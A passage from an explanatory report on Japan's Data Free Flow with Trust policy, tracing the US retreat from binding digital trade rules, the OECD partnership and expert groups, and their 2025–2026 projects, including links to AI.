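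Wyden attacked the decision. Business associations expressed their "profound concern and disappointment" to the White House in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to NSC and NEC on Digital Trade and WTO* (2023). CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows* points out that Congress had approved the abandoned objectives, by 385 votes to 41 in the House. But the House was voting on the whole trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, so the vote is weaker evidence of members' views on data.

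Arasasingham and Goodman had been right that Washington would not support DFFT through binding trade rules. They had expected reluctance, but the administration went further and dropped proposals it had already made. The January brief's advice to build on the earlier agreements had failed for the time being.

### What the OECD set up

The regulatory track survived, partly because it required less of governments. In their statement of December 1, 2023, the G7 digital ministers, including the American side, called the OECD well suited to host the IAP and asked for quick first projects. They wanted to find what existing national approaches had in common, and did not ask any government to repeal a law.

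The IAP has three parts, according to *Institutional Arrangement for Partnership (IAP)*, a page from Japan's Digital Agency. The OECD provides the secretariat. An existing OECD committee, made up of governments, makes policy. Working groups of officials, experts and other interested parties advise the committee and carry out projects. This structure is very close to the one in the CSIS brief's fourth recommendation.

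Kono Taro, one of the Japanese ministers who chaired the April meeting, defended the mixed membership in the McCain Institute's *Data free flow with trust*. He argued that a forum of governments alone would not be enough because most technical expertise is in companies and universities. Cory had worried that the forum would become a talk shop, and Kono's answer was to have several small groups, each with one subject, instead of a single large conference.

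Kono dates the OECD's group of experts, the DFFT Expert Community, to December 2023. The Digital Agency's *第3回国際データガバナンスアドバイザリー委員会 資料* (2026), slides for a Japanese advisory committee, gives December 2024. Kono's date is more likely, since the Digital Agency's *Digital Minister Kono attended the OECD Ministerial Council Meeting 2024* (2024) already describes an expert community as half of the arrangement.

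### DFFT in 2025 and 2026

By March 2026, the experts had projects on four subjects, according to the Digital Agency slides. One group compares national rules on data transfers and looks for ways to make them more consistent. Another collects examples of privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organizations use data without exposing all of it. The other two work on cross-border payments and health data, and the agency expected to add a project on data in supply chains.

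Japan has also taken the work to Southeast Asia, where several governments had been wary of binding digital rules in IPEF. In January 2025, ASEAN ministers approved a Japanese package on data governance. That year, Japan built a prototype system that gathers the region's data laws and guidelines in one place, and compared domestic laws with the requirements of the privacy certification system that the CSIS authors had recommended. Much of this useful groundwork helps companies find and understand rules that still differ between countries.

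In *Realizing Data Free Flow with Trust*, Tan (2025) found that approaches to data governance were still fragmented and that geopolitical tension and AI were changing them further. Because multilateral agreement was difficult, she advised the G7 to use existing regional frameworks and to match safeguards to the level of risk. Her advice is close to the CSIS authors' third recommendation.

AI is the main addition to the case for DFFT. Arasasingham and Goodman did not discuss it in their DFFT brief, although they and their colleagues had covered it in January. G7 leaders linked trusted data flows to developing and using trustworthy AI at their June 2025 summit in Canada. The chair of a G20 digital meeting in South Africa made a similar connection that September. The OECD's *Data free flow with trust* now begins with the growing dependence of AI and digital services on cross-border data.

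The Japanese government also treats AI as a risk. A working group on data security warned in March 2026 that organizations using generative AI have difficulty knowing in advance how it will process their data, according to the Digital Agency slides. The group thought insisting on zero risk would discourage useful transfers, and advised reducing risk to a level society could accept. This advice is closer to a working standard for trust than the G7's list of tools, but countries can still disagree about what is acceptable.

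At the OECD's annual ministerial meeting in June 2025, Taira Masaaki, then Japan's digital minister, asked for stronger committees on data governance to work with the experts, according to the Digital Agency's *Digital Minister Taira attended the OECD Ministerial Council Meeting 2025* (2025). At the next year's meeting, a Japanese vice-minister explained how Japan hoped to move DFFT "from concept to implementation," according to the agency's *Vice-Minister Misumi attended the OECD Ministerial Meeting 2026* (2026). Arasasingham and Goodman had described Japan's goal for 2023 in almost the same words.
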